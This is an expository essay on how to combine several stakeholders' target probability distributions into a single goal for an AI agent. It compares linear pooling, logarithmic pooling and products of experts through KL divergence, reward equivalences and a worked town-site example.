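# Combining several people's target distributions into one goal for an AI agent

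## Goals written as target distributions

A target distribution is a goal stated as probabilities. Whoever sets the goal lists the outcomes that an artificial agent can help bring about and gives each one a probability. The agent then acts so that the outcomes occur with probabilities as close to those as possible. The more familiar way to state a goal is a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible on average. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from feedback on their actions, mostly uses rewards. That practice rests on the "reward hypothesis", the idea that every decision problem can be stated as maximising some reward. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, call it an assumption and refer readers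 to the debate over whether it holds.

Target distributions are particularly interesting when several people have a claim on what one agent does. Each person can write down a target, and a pooling rule, which is a function that turns several distributions into one, can combine them into a single goal. Statisticians have long used such rules to combine experts' forecasts. The stakes are different with goals, because the inputs represent people's wishes and the resulting distribution affects what people get.

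### How an agent pursues a distribution

A town has one vacant site that can become a sports ground (A), a library (B) or a park (C), and an AI agent's decisions determine which. A stakeholder is a person or group whose wishes the agent's goal should reflect. Stakeholder 1 has the target distribution p = (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) over A, B and C, in that order. The agent's actions produce an achieved distribution q, which gives the actual probability of each outcome.

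The agent needs a measure of how far q lies from p, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The sum runs over the outcomes x and uses the natural logarithm. The result is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping q and p changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Reverse KL, KL(q||p), averages over what the agent achieves, while forward KL, KL(p||q), averages over the target. If the agent gave each building a one-in-three chance, its reverse KL from stakeholder 1's target would be 0.85 and its forward KL 0.53. The names vary across the literature. For example, *f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) uses "forward" for the divergence averaged over the agent's own behaviour. The direction matters when the agent cannot reach the target exactly.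 Most work on agents minimises reverse KL.

Expanding the logarithm splits reverse KL into two parts:

KL(q||p) = −H(q) − Σ q(x) log p(x)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches log 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average of log p plus the entropy. The log p term works exactly like a reward of −0.22 for the sports ground, −1.71 for the park and −3.91 for the library, and the entropy term adds a bonus for variety.

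The entropy bonus changes which plan the agent prefers. Without it, the best plan is to build the sports ground for certain, with an average reward of −0.22. Building each thing with its target probability has a lower average reward, −0.57, but gains 0.57 in entropy, which brings the divergence down to zero. The certain sports ground has no entropy, so its divergence stays at 0.22. Rewards alone could not make the agent prefer a lottery to its best outcome, because the lottery's average reward can never exceed that outcome's reward. At most, a reward maximiser would be indifferent between the two. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, describe the combined objective as "optimize a function but don't be too confident."

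### Where the idea comes from

In control theory, the engineering of steering machines and processes, this method is called fully probabilistic design. *Sharing of Knowledge and Preferences among Imperfect Bayesian Participants* (Kárný and Guy, 2010) explains the reasoning behind it. An engineer ordinarily starts with a performance index, which assigns a loss to each way the system might behave, and looks for the strategy with the lowest expected loss. That strategy, together with a model of the environment, implies a probability distribution over everything the system might do. The engineer can then drop the index and state the goal as this "ideal" distribution. The best available strategy is the one whose actual behaviour has the smallest reverse KL from it. Kárný and Guy claim that this extends standard Bayesian design and expresses knowledge, constraints and preferences in a single language.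 They also use it to merge the distributions of several participants.

The method also covers agents that make many decisions in a row. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (Kungurtsev and Russo, 2026) describes the classical result, in which the designer specifies a target for the whole sequence of states and actions and solves the problem backwards from the last step. At each step, the best policy multiplies each action's target probability by exp(−ω), where ω is the divergence still to come if the agent takes that action, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Actions that lead to larger divergence later lose probability, though they seldom drop to zero. The backward pass works because the KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the divergences of its steps. Kungurtsev and Russo replace KL with a more general divergence that lacks this property, and they have to repeat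 the whole pass many times to reach a solution.

Active inference, a closely related theory of brains and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that an agent predicts the observations it prefers and acts to make those predictions come true. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes a version with an explicit preference distribution over states. One term of the agent's objective, called risk, is the KL divergence from the states the agent expects under a plan to the states it prefers. Other terms favour plans that help the agent learn about its surroundings.

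Hafner and colleagues, including Friston, describe perception and action as minimising a single divergence. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It distinguishes matching a distribution from maximising probability under it. In their account, an active inference agent with nothing left to learn would settle on the single input it considers most probable, whereas a divergence minimiser would keep sampling inputs in the target proportions. Torresan and colleagues' risk term is a full divergence, including entropy, so agents labelled "active inference" may do either.

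### From rewards to targets and back

A reward function r becomes a target once the designer adds a baseline distribution q0, a shared starting distribution against which to measure wishes, and a temperature β, a positive number that sets how sharply rewards turn into probabilities:

p(x) = q0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting this p into the divergence gives

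KL(q||p) = KL(q||q0) − (1/β) Σ q(x) r(x) + log Z

The last term does not depend on what the agent does, so minimising the whole expression is the same as maximising the average reward minus β times the divergence from the baseline. With a uniform baseline, the penalty reduces to the plain entropy bonus. In some control problems the baseline is the system's passive dynamics, meaning what would happen if nobody intervened, and the penalty then applies to every departure from those dynamics.

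The conversion also works in reverse, since r(x) = β log [p(x)/q0(x)] plus any constant. For stakeholder 1, with a uniform baseline and β = 1, the reward for the sports ground is 1.49 higher than for the park, and the reward for the park is 2.20 higher than for the library. With the same rewards, lowering the temperature to β = 0.5 sharpens the target to about (0.951, 0.001, 0.048), and raising it to β = 2 flattens the target to (0.61, 0.10, 0.29). As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy stops mattering and the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximiser. Hafner and colleagues note that expected utility reappears in this limit.

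*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same exponential from information theory. An efficient code for outcomes that follow a distribution p gives outcome x a description of length −log p(x), so likely outcomes get short descriptions. The post shows that maximising any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes is equivalent to minimising the world's description length under a code for the distribution proportional to exp(αu). Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes no choices, so α can be any positive number, and one utility function corresponds to a whole family of targets.

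Minimising expected description length is equivalent to minimising divergence only where the agent's actions leave the entropy unchanged. Expected description length is only the log p part of the objective. It equals the entropy plus the divergence, so an agent that minimises it always builds the sports ground. According to johnswentworth, one can always keep the entropy fixed by widening what counts as the outcome. Suppose the outcome includes both the building and the result of a random number generator that runs whatever happens. The total entropy is then the same whether the agent uses the result or ignores it. If the target is indifferent to the generator, the agent can only improve the average of log p, so it builds the sports ground every time. Whether a divergence minimiser randomises over buildings therefore depends on which variables its target covers, and here the target covers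 only the building.

### What the distribution form adds and loses

The main advantage of writing a goal as a target distribution is that the goal can be a mixture. Someone who wants a town with mostly sports grounds and a fair number of parks can state the proportions, whereas if each building is rewarded separately, a run of identical buildings is at least as good as any mixture. Agarwal and colleagues cite a related result by Abel and others from 2021, that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. Hafner and colleagues make a broader claim, that every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. However, they concede that one can describe any settled system as a divergence minimiser by naming its actual behaviour as the target, and such a description tells us little about what anybody wants.

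Converting rewards to probabilities loses information. The constant in r cancels, so a target cannot show whether a stakeholder loves all three buildings or hates them all. The reward, temperature and baseline also cannot be recovered from p alone. For example, (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) could come from mild preferences and a low temperature, or from strong preferences and a high temperature. This will cause problems when two people's targets have to be put on the same scale.

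The target also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose the council splits "park" into two designs that stakeholder 1 likes equally, and the designer recomputes the target from the same rewards with a uniform baseline over the four options. The park's total probability rises from 0.18 to about 0.31, although nobody's wishes have changed. The designer can prevent this by splitting the park's original baseline probability of one third between the two designs.

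Unlimited utilities can also prevent a proper target distribution from existing. If each paperclip is worth one unit and there is no cap on paperclips, exp(αu) sums to infinity and cannot be normalised. In the discussion under the post, johnswentworth suggests leaving such a distribution unnormalised and comparing outcomes only by the differences in their code lengths. The site has three outcomes, so the problem does not arise there.

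### Three readings of "I want C with probability 0.18"

The formulas don't specify what a stakeholder means by a number. There are at least three plausible meanings, none of which is a forecast (stakeholder 1 is not predicting a park).

Under the frequency reading, the number is a share over many occasions. Given a hundred similar sites, stakeholder 1 wants about eighty sports grounds, two libraries and eighteen parks. Agarwal and colleagues come closest to this reading, since their agents compare a goal distribution with the proportions in which they actually visit each state. The choices need not be random, since a planner who assigned the hundred sites by a fixed schedule would meet the target as well as one who rolled dice for each site.

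Under the lottery reading, a single draw decides what is built on one site, and the park should have an 18 per cent chance of winning. This wish about procedure makes sense for a person who thinks neighbours with other tastes deserve some chance, and it implies that she prefers the draw to a guaranteed sports ground. Someone who just likes sports grounds best would see the 20 per cent chance of not getting one as a loss.

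The third reading treats the number as a strength of preference. The 0.18 then has meaning only relative to the 0.80 and the 0.02, and only for a given temperature and baseline. On the scale used earlier, it places the park 1.49 units below the sports ground and 2.20 above the library. Under this reading, no stakeholder is asking for a random choice. The best result for stakeholder 1 alone is the sports ground for certain, and an agent that matches her target distribution gives her something worse one time in five.

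Torresan and colleagues' experiment shows the third reading in practice. They trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one, ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. Some had "hard" goals, with nearly all the preference probability on the final tile. Others had "soft" goals, which spread probability over the tiles according to their distance from it. The probability on a halfway tile marked it as better than the tiles further back. It cannot have meant that agents should end up there in some fraction of episodes, because success was measured by arrival at the final tile. When the agents also had a separate target for each time step, the hard-goal agents all succeeded from episode 8 onwards, while some soft-goal agents still failed occasionally. With one fixed target, the soft goals did slightly better, 15 per cent against 14.2, but the gap and the test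 are too small to show much about which kind is better.

A divergence minimiser suits the first two readings directly. Under the third, its randomising needs a separate justification. One possible justification is that the stated preferences may be wrong, so the agent should not rely on them completely. Hafner and colleagues list protection against a misspecified model as one interpretation of the entropy term. The easiest way to find out which reading applies is to ask stakeholder 1 whether she would swap a guaranteed sports ground for the 80/2/18 draw.

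### Two stakeholders and one site

Stakeholder 2 wants the library as much as stakeholder 1 wants the sports ground. The two targets are

p_1 = (0.80, 0.02, 0.18)

p_2 = (0.02, 0.80, 0.18)

and the stakeholders count equally, with weight 1/2 each, wherever no other weights appear. The agent can follow only one course of action on the site, and that course produces one achieved distribution q. Since the divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, no q brings both divergences to zero. The reverse KL of some possible plans shows the conflict.

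| Plan | From stakeholder 1's target | From stakeholder 2's target |
|---|---|---|
| Sports ground for certain | 0.22 | 3.91 |
| Library for certain | 3.91 | 0.22 |
| Park for certain | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Coin toss between sports ground and library | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Equal chance of all three | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Copy of stakeholder 1's target | 0 | 2.88 |

The two columns are not enough for the agent to choose a plan. Equal chances of all three are better than the coin toss for both stakeholders, but the table doesn't rank equal chances against the certain sports ground, which is better for one stakeholder and much worse for the other. Giving each stakeholder a separate agent would not resolve the disagreement, because the agents would compete for the same plot. With a single target, each plan has one divergence, and the agent can pick the plan with the smallest.

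The park shows the effect of the pooling rule most clearly. Both stakeholders rank it second, with a probability of 0.18, and each gives the other's favourite 0.02. One could argue that the pooled goal should keep the park at 0.18 because that is the only number they agree on, or that it should raise the park well above 0.18 because it is the only outcome neither of them strongly opposes.

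## Linear pooling: averaging the targets

The simplest way to turn several targets into one is to average them. Each stakeholder i has a weight w_i, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the linear pool is

p_lin(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x)

where the sum runs over the stakeholders. With equal weights, the sports ground gets ½(0.80) + ½(0.02) = 0.41 and the library gets the same. The park gets ½(0.18) + ½(0.18) = 0.18. The pooled target is therefore (0.41, 0.41, 0.18). If stakeholder 1 spoke for 70 per cent of the residents and had a weight of 0.7, it would be (0.566, 0.254, 0.18).

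The formula comes from work on combining beliefs. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), trace it at least to a 1961 paper by Stone, though *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) notes that it is usually attributed to Laplace.

The average is also the best compromise by one particular measure. Suppose the designer wants the distribution q with the smallest weighted total of forward KL divergences from the stakeholders' targets. That total splits into two parts:

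Σ w_i KL(p_i||q) = Σ w_i KL(p_i||p_lin) + KL(p_lin||q)

The first part does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals the linear pool. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove the same result in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, but call this direction "reverse". In the town, an agent that matches the pool leaves each stakeholder with a forward KL of 0.47, against 0.53 if all three buildings were equally likely. Reverse KL reverses the ranking, with 0.96 for the pool and 0.85 for equal chances. Forward KL mainly penalises a plan for giving too little probability to things a stakeholder wants, while reverse KL mainly penalises giving too much to things she doesn't want, so the linear pool is good at including people's wishes but bad at excluding what they dislike.

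### Drawing one stakeholder at random

An agent can follow the linear pool without calculating it. It draws a stakeholder with probability equal to that person's weight, and then draws a building from that person's target. The sports ground is chosen with probability ½(0.80) + ½(0.02), as before. Someone who sees only the finished building cannot tell which method the agent used. The two methods match as long as the agent can produce any distribution.

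Social choice theorists, who study how groups make decisions, call this kind of procedure a random dictatorship, and Lee and colleagues apply the name to the linear pool. Whoever the draw selects decides alone. If one stakeholder has a weight of one, the rule is an ordinary dictatorship. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) describes the classic version, in which the group puts every ballot in a hat, draws one and adopts the option ranked first on it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls random dictatorship the most prevalent rule that chooses by lottery.

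Gibbard's version uses only each person's first choice. In the town, it would be a coin toss between the sports ground and the library, with no chance of a park. The linear pool samples from the selected person's whole target, so the park keeps its probability of 0.18. The difference shrinks as the targets get sharper. If both stakeholders' targets came from the same rewards at half the temperature, the pool would give the sports ground and the library about 0.476 each and the park about 0.048. As the temperature nears zero, the pool approaches Gibbard's coin toss.

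### Capped influence and no veto

A stakeholder who replaces p_i with some other target p_i′ changes the pooled probability of an outcome by w_i [p_i′(x) − p_i(x)], which is at most w_i in either direction. Given stakeholder 2's target, stakeholder 1 can therefore set the pooled probability of the sports ground anywhere from 0.01 to 0.51. In a town of a thousand residents with equal weights, no resident can change any outcome's pooled probability by more than 0.001, however extreme her target is.

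The cap also means that nobody has a veto. Suppose stakeholder 2 lives beside the site, strongly objects to floodlights, and moves his 0.02 for the sports ground to the library. The sports ground's pooled probability falls only from 0.41 to 0.40. Lee and colleagues list the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of the rule. An outcome's pooled probability is zero only if every stakeholder with a positive weight gives it zero.

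This is a serious problem when one of the outcomes is terrible. If one resident in a thousand has a target that gives probability 1 to an outcome all the others find abhorrent, the pooled target gives that outcome a probability of 0.001. Over a thousand independent decisions, the chance that it happens at least once is about 63 per cent. A designer could remove such outcomes before pooling, but someone would have to decide which ones to remove, and averaging doesn't help with that decision.

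### Separate peaks and ignored compromises

Averaging target distributions preserves conflicting preferences rather than producing a compromise. Suppose two people share an office, and one's target is concentrated around 18 degrees and the other's around 24. Their linear pool has a peak at each temperature and almost nothing at 21. An agent that matches this pool will please one of them each day but will almost never choose a temperature that both could accept.

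The park also gains nothing from being both stakeholders' second choice, because the average of 0.18 and 0.18 is 0.18. It would get the same 0.18 if one stakeholder gave it 0.36 and the other gave it zero. The linear pool therefore can't distinguish an outcome that both people can accept from one that divides them.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, use this weakness to argue for other lotteries. In their main example, each of three factions has a favourite that the other two dislike, but the first two factions like a fourth option, the compromise, almost as much as their own favourites. If the factions make up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the voters, drawing a ballot at random gives their favourites those same chances and gives the compromise none. The two methods that Heitzig and Simmons propose would give the compromise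 a 75 per cent chance and leave the third faction's favourite with 25 per cent.

They also simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 per cent for the least-liked option to 100 for the favourite. Random ballots averaged 57 per cent, their own two methods 61, and most of the majority-based methods 67. Ignoring compromises therefore lowered satisfaction only modestly in these simulations. The voters were artificial, and the random ballots counted only first choices, which puts compromises at a greater disadvantage than averaging whole targets does.

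### The pool written as a reward

The effect of averaging is easier to see in terms of rewards. If each target comes from a reward function r_i, a temperature β_i and a shared baseline q0, then

p_lin(x) = q0(x) Σ (w_i/Z_i) exp(r_i(x)/β_i)

where Z_i is the constant that makes stakeholder i's target sum to one. An agent working at temperature β would behave in the same way if it had the single reward

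r_lin(x) = β log Σ (w_i/Z_i) exp(r_i(x)/β_i)

The exponential makes large rewards count for far more than small ones. With a uniform baseline, a temperature of 1 and a reward of zero for each stakeholder's least favourite building, Stakeholder 1's rewards are 3.69 for the sports ground, 0 for the library and 2.20 for the park. Their exponentials are 40, 1 and 9. Stakeholder 2's exponentials are 1, 40 and 9. Both sets add up to 50, so the Z_i terms cancel. The averages are 20.5, 20.5 and 9, and their logarithms give pooled rewards of 3.02, 3.02 and 2.20.

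The sports ground scores 3.02 even though it is stakeholder 2's last choice. If his dislike of it were unlimited, his term in the average would fall from 1 to 0, and the score would drop only to about 3.00. One person's enthusiasm is therefore enough to give an outcome a high reward, which another person's dislike can barely reduce.

van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, use almost the same formula to combine tasks for a single agent, and describe the result as an "OR" of goals: the agent achieves one goal or the other. They prove that an agent which has already solved each task separately can solve the combined one without further learning. The proof requires that actions have predictable effects and that the tasks differ only in the rewards at their end points. An earlier paper on control theory, *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), describes how the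 mixing works when a task takes many steps. The combined controller blends simpler controllers, each with its own goal, and a controller counts for more when it is making progress towards its goal and that goal fits the current task.

When the designer averages normalised targets, each person keeps exactly her own weight at every temperature. Van Niekerk and colleagues, who combine tasks rather than people, leave out the Z_i terms, so the size of the raw rewards affects the mix. For example, adding one unit to all of stakeholder 2's rewards leaves his target unchanged, but without the Z_i terms it would raise his share of an equally weighted mix from 50 to 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, and to 88 per cent at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, their combined reward becomes the largest reward that any task offers, and the weights no longer matter.

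### Many sites or one

The argument for linear pooling is strongest under the frequency reading, where a target is a set of shares over many occasions. With a hundred sites, the town would get about 41 sports grounds, 41 libraries and 18 parks. Each group gets some of the buildings it asked for, and its share grows in proportion to its weight. Heitzig and Simmons point out that under majority voting even a faction with 49 per cent of the seats may be unable to influence any decision. Under linear pooling, such a faction directs 49 per cent of the probability. If two districts separately arrive at the same pooled target, merging them also leaves that target unchanged.

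A fixed schedule would again work as well as a random draw. The council could also split a budget 41/41/18, since such methods can divide money or parliamentary seats as well as chances of winning, as Heitzig and Simmons observe.

If the agent uses chance, it should make a fresh draw for each decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies random dictatorship as a way to decide how an AI system should respond to many queries. Under its assumptions, picking one person to settle every query has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as picking someone new each time, but the actual results can be very different. If the agent drew one stakeholder for all hundred sites, the town would end up with about 80 sports grounds and 2 libraries, or the other way round. Heitzig and Simmons give the example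 of newlyweds. Few people would flip a coin to decide which spouse rules the household, but flipping coins over everyday decisions is more reasonable, because the stakes are lower and the wins even out.

The town has only one site, and a building may stand for fifty years. Under the lottery reading, the linear pool can still be fair in the sense that each side had a 41 per cent chance of getting its favourite. A stakeholder who wanted her neighbours to have a chance may be satisfied with this even if she loses. But only the chances before the draw are fair, and later decisions may never make up for the result. The linear pool also handles zeros badly under this reading, because a person who gives an outcome zero is asking for it to be left out of the draw, and the pool includes it anyway if somebody else gives it some probability. Gibbard judged random dictatorship, along with a wider family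 of similar schemes, "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

The linear pool looks worst on the third reading, in which the numbers express strength of preference. On the reward scale above, a draw from the pool gives each stakeholder an average reward of 0.41 × 3.69 + 0.18 × 2.20 = 1.91, while building the park for certain gives each of them 2.20. Both would prefer the park to the lottery, so the agent's randomising benefits nobody. Gibbard proved that this kind of waste is hard to avoid. With three or more options, if a voting scheme based on rankings never rewards a voter for misstating her ranking and never picks a lottery that everyone would trade for another one, it must make one fixed person the dictator.

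A rule that uses more than rankings can do better. In the Nash Lottery, one of Heitzig and Simmons's methods, each voter gives every option a numerical rating, and the rule chooses the probabilities that maximise Σ log(voter i's average rating). Suppose each stakeholder rates her favourite 1 and her least favourite 0. On the same reward scale, each would rate the park 2.20/3.69, or about 0.60. Since this is above one half, the Nash Lottery chooses the park with certainty. If the park's rating were below one half, it would choose each of the two favourites with equal probability. Heitzig and Simmons prove that the method distributes power among groups of voters in proportion to their size, so stakeholders can have proportional influence without compromise options being ignored.

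Strength of preference causes a further problem when a few people care a great deal and most care only a little. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, in the version that gives the selected person her ideal result, can then lose almost all of the achievable welfare, because it usually carries out the majority's weak wish at the minority's expense. In their data on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, it lost only a limited fraction, although on the chatbot data it still left some people worse off than random responses would have. Averaging whole targets gives the majority's choice less probability in such cases, provided that everyone's target uses the same temperature. If 99 residents mildly prefer one of two buildings and have targets of (0.55, 0.45), while the last resident gives that building zero, it gets 0.54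 in the linear pool, compared with 0.99 if only first choices count.

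## Logarithmic pooling and products of experts: multiplying the targets

Multiplying the targets, instead of averaging them, moves probability towards outcomes that every stakeholder can accept. The designer raises each stakeholder's probability for an outcome to some power a_i, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to sum to one:

p_mult(x) = (1/Z) Π p_i(x)^(a_i)

The product runs over the stakeholders, and Z is the sum of the unscaled products over all outcomes. If the exponents are weights w_i that sum to one, the rule is the logarithmic pool, a weighted geometric average. If every exponent is one, it is the product of experts. Statisticians use the logarithmic pool to combine forecasts. The product of experts comes from machine learning. Hinton (1999) proposed it in *Products of Experts* to combine several models of the same data.

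The two rules give these results in the town, with the linear pool for comparison:

| | Sports ground | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Geometric averages before rescaling | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.416 |
| Plain products before rescaling | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Product of experts | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.503 |

Both rules make the park the most likely building, although each stakeholder gave it only 0.18.

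Hinton describes a simple but slow way to sample from a product of experts. Each stakeholder draws a building from their own target, and both keep redrawing until their draws match. In each round, both draw the park with probability 0.032 and both draw the sports ground with probability 0.016, so the park is twice as common among the matches. A match takes about sixteen rounds on average. In the linear pool, by contrast, one randomly chosen person decides alone.

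The logarithmic pool with equal weights works the same way if each stakeholder first flattens their target by taking square roots and rescaling. For stakeholder 1 this gives (0.61, 0.10, 0.29), the target she would have at twice the temperature. With n equally weighted stakeholders, the product of experts is the logarithmic pool at 1/n of the temperature. The two rules rank the outcomes in the same order, but the product is sharper.

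### Why shared second choices rise

The geometric average of two different numbers is smaller than their arithmetic average, and the gap grows as the numbers move apart. The sports ground's probabilities, 0.80 and 0.02, have an arithmetic average of 0.41 but a geometric average of only 0.126. The park's two probabilities are equal, so its average is 0.18 either way. Because the stakeholders disagree about the other two options, the three geometric averages add up to only Z = 0.433, and dividing by Z raises the park from 0.18 to 0.416.

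The logarithmic pool also raises the agreed probability whenever stakeholders give one outcome the same positive probability but disagree about others. Z is one if all the targets are identical and less than one otherwise, so dividing by Z increases the probability they agreed on. But if one stakeholder gave the park 0.36 and the other gave it zero, the pool would give it zero.

Elkin and Pettigrew have a milder example from forecasting. Two people both give dry weather a 50 per cent chance. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses those two numbers. Their logarithmic pool gives dry weather 52 per cent. This looks odd for a forecast, since a disagreement about the kind of rain seems irrelevant to whether it will rain. For a goal, whether such an increase is a problem depends on what the numbers mean. A stakeholder who meant 0.18 as a share of a hundred sites asked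 for eighteen parks and would get about forty-two. If the numbers express strength of preference, the increase is to be expected from a compromise.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a more extreme example. One expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04, 49.98 and 49.98 per cent, and another gives 49.98, 0.04 and 49.98. The logarithmic pool is roughly 2.7, 2.7 and 94.6 per cent. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that this is sensible if both experts are calibrated, meaning that events they call 10 per cent likely happen 10 per cent of the time, because each expert has then found strong evidence against a different outcome. The result also makes sense for wishes. If two people each strongly object to a different one of three buildings but would be happy with either of the others, they should probably get the one that neither objects to.

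### The divergence that remains

The linear pool has the smallest weighted total of forward KL divergences from the stakeholders' targets. The logarithmic pool has the same property for reverse KL. Expanding the logarithms gives

Σ w_i KL(q||p_i) = KL(q||p_log) − log Z

Since Z does not depend on q, the left side is smallest when q equals the logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues also prove this. An agent that matches the pool leaves each stakeholder in the town with a reverse KL of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for equal chances of all three buildings and 0.96 for the linear pool. The forward KL is worse, at 0.60 compared with 0.47 for the linear pool. The logarithmic pool is better at avoiding what people dislike, but it gives less probability to what each of them likes most.

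An agent that minimises reverse KL therefore needs no separate pooling step. If it minimises the weighted average of its divergences from the individual targets, it will behave exactly as if its target were the logarithmic pool. This holds even when the agent cannot reach every distribution, because the two objectives differ only by the constant −log Z.

The constant −log Z measures a benefit when pooling forecasts and a loss when pooling goals. Hinton points out that if q is the true distribution of some data, the pool's divergence from q is smaller than the experts' average divergence by −log Z. Disagreement between forecasters therefore helps, because their errors partly cancel. When the p_i are stakeholders' targets, −log Z is the smallest average divergence the agent can achieve. It is 0.84 in the town example and would be zero if the stakeholders agreed.

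### A weighted sum of rewards

When the targets come from rewards with a shared baseline, each p_i(x) is proportional to q0(x) exp(r_i(x)/β_i). Raising each target to the power w_i and multiplying gives q0 to the power Σ w_i, which is just q0, and the exponents add up:

p_log(x) ∝ q0(x) exp(Σ w_i r_i(x)/β_i)

The pool's normalising constant absorbs those of the separate targets. An agent that follows the logarithmic pool therefore behaves as if it had a single reward function, the weighted sum of the stakeholders' rewards, each divided by its temperature.

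In the town, the logarithmic pool ranks the park first because the park's reward is 2.20 for both stakeholders, while the sports ground's rewards of 3.69 and 0 average 1.84, as do the library's. The linear pool put the sports ground and the library ahead because it averages the exponentials of the rewards, which let one person's enthusiasm outweigh the other's dislike.

The weighted sum has a long history in welfare economics. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if a group and its members all rank gambles by expected utility, and the group never overrides a preference that all its members share, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Lee and colleagues, citing this tradition, treat log p_i as member i's utility, take the weighted average, and convert the result back into probabilities, which gives the logarithmic pool.

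However, Harsanyi's group would always build the park, because the park has the highest total. An agent that matches the logarithmic pool builds it only 42 per cent of the time, because of the entropy term in the divergence. Each stakeholder's average reward is then 1.99, a little above the linear pool's 1.91 but below the 2.20 of a guaranteed park. Harsanyi's argument also does not determine the weights. In the pool, reward i counts in proportion to w_i/β_i, so a stakeholder with a sharp target has more influence than one with the same weight and a flat target.

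Engineers already use the equivalence to combine language models. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with several copies of one reference model, each trained further on a different reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. Each copy therefore has the exponential form above, with the reference model as its baseline. To write a response, the method raises each model's probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) to that model's chosen weight, multiplies the results across models, and picks the token with the largest product. The user can change the weights without retraining the models or knowing the reward functions. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same sum-of-rewards formula to diffusion models, which generate data such as images by gradually removing noise.

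With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, Shi and colleagues' method earned 12.8 per cent more reward overall than averaging the models' internal parameters. It did worse than retraining a model on the combined reward when the goal was to balance harmlessness and humour, though retraining takes much more computation. The method only approximates pooling whole responses, because exact pooling needs the constant Z, and computing Z means going through every possible response. The rewards measured different qualities of a response rather than different people's preferences, so the experiments show that the arithmetic works but not that people would be happy with the result.

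The same sum can emerge without anyone choosing it. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents that repeatedly revise their own distributions while observing one another's. In one version, each agent starts a round from a weighted geometric average of the distributions it observes, then tilts that average towards its own rewards. Because the rewards enter again in every round, the distributions keep sharpening until all the agents put all their probability on the response with the largest Σ (π_i/β_i) r_i, where π_i is agent i's share of the network's long-run attention.

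Vojnović's example shows how much the size of a reward can matter. A central agent has a quarter of the influence and gives three responses rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3. Two other agents share the remaining influence equally, and both give them rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. At equal temperatures, the weighted sum is 1.5 for the central agent's favourite and 0.75 for the response that the other two prefer, so the minority's favourite wins. In another version, the agents judge a response by how often it beats the responses currently in use. Even the strongest preference can then count for no more than a 100% win rate, and the majority's favourite wins.

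### Vetoes and floors

Any stakeholder can veto an option in the logarithmic pool by giving it zero probability, because the pool multiplies the stakeholders' probabilities. When stakeholder 2 moved his 0.02 for the sports ground to the library because of the floodlights, the linear pool barely changed. In the logarithmic pool, the same move cuts the sports ground from 0.292 to zero and raises the library to 0.416 and the park to 0.584. The sports ground falls to zero whatever his weight, as long as it is positive. Lee and colleagues regard this veto as protection for members against outcomes they absolutely detest. The veto would also let one resident in a town of a thousand block a building that the other 999 want.

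The two rules differ in how they treat very small probabilities above zero. If one of a thousand residents lowers an outcome's probability to one in a million, her factor in an equally weighted logarithmic pool is 0.000001 to the power 0.001, or about 0.986, so her objection barely changes the result. In the product of experts, her factor is the full 0.000001, which is close to a veto at any group size. In a large group that uses the logarithmic pool, a member can therefore veto an outcome by giving it a probability of exactly zero, but giving it a tiny probability has almost no effect.

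Zeros can also make the rule fail completely. If stakeholder 1 will accept only the sports ground and stakeholder 2 only the library, every building gets a zero from at least one of them. All the products are then zero, so Z is zero and the products can't be rescaled to sum to 1. The same happens with the resident from the previous section who gives probability 1 to an outcome that everyone else gives zero. The others rightly block her outcome, but her zeros also block all of theirs.

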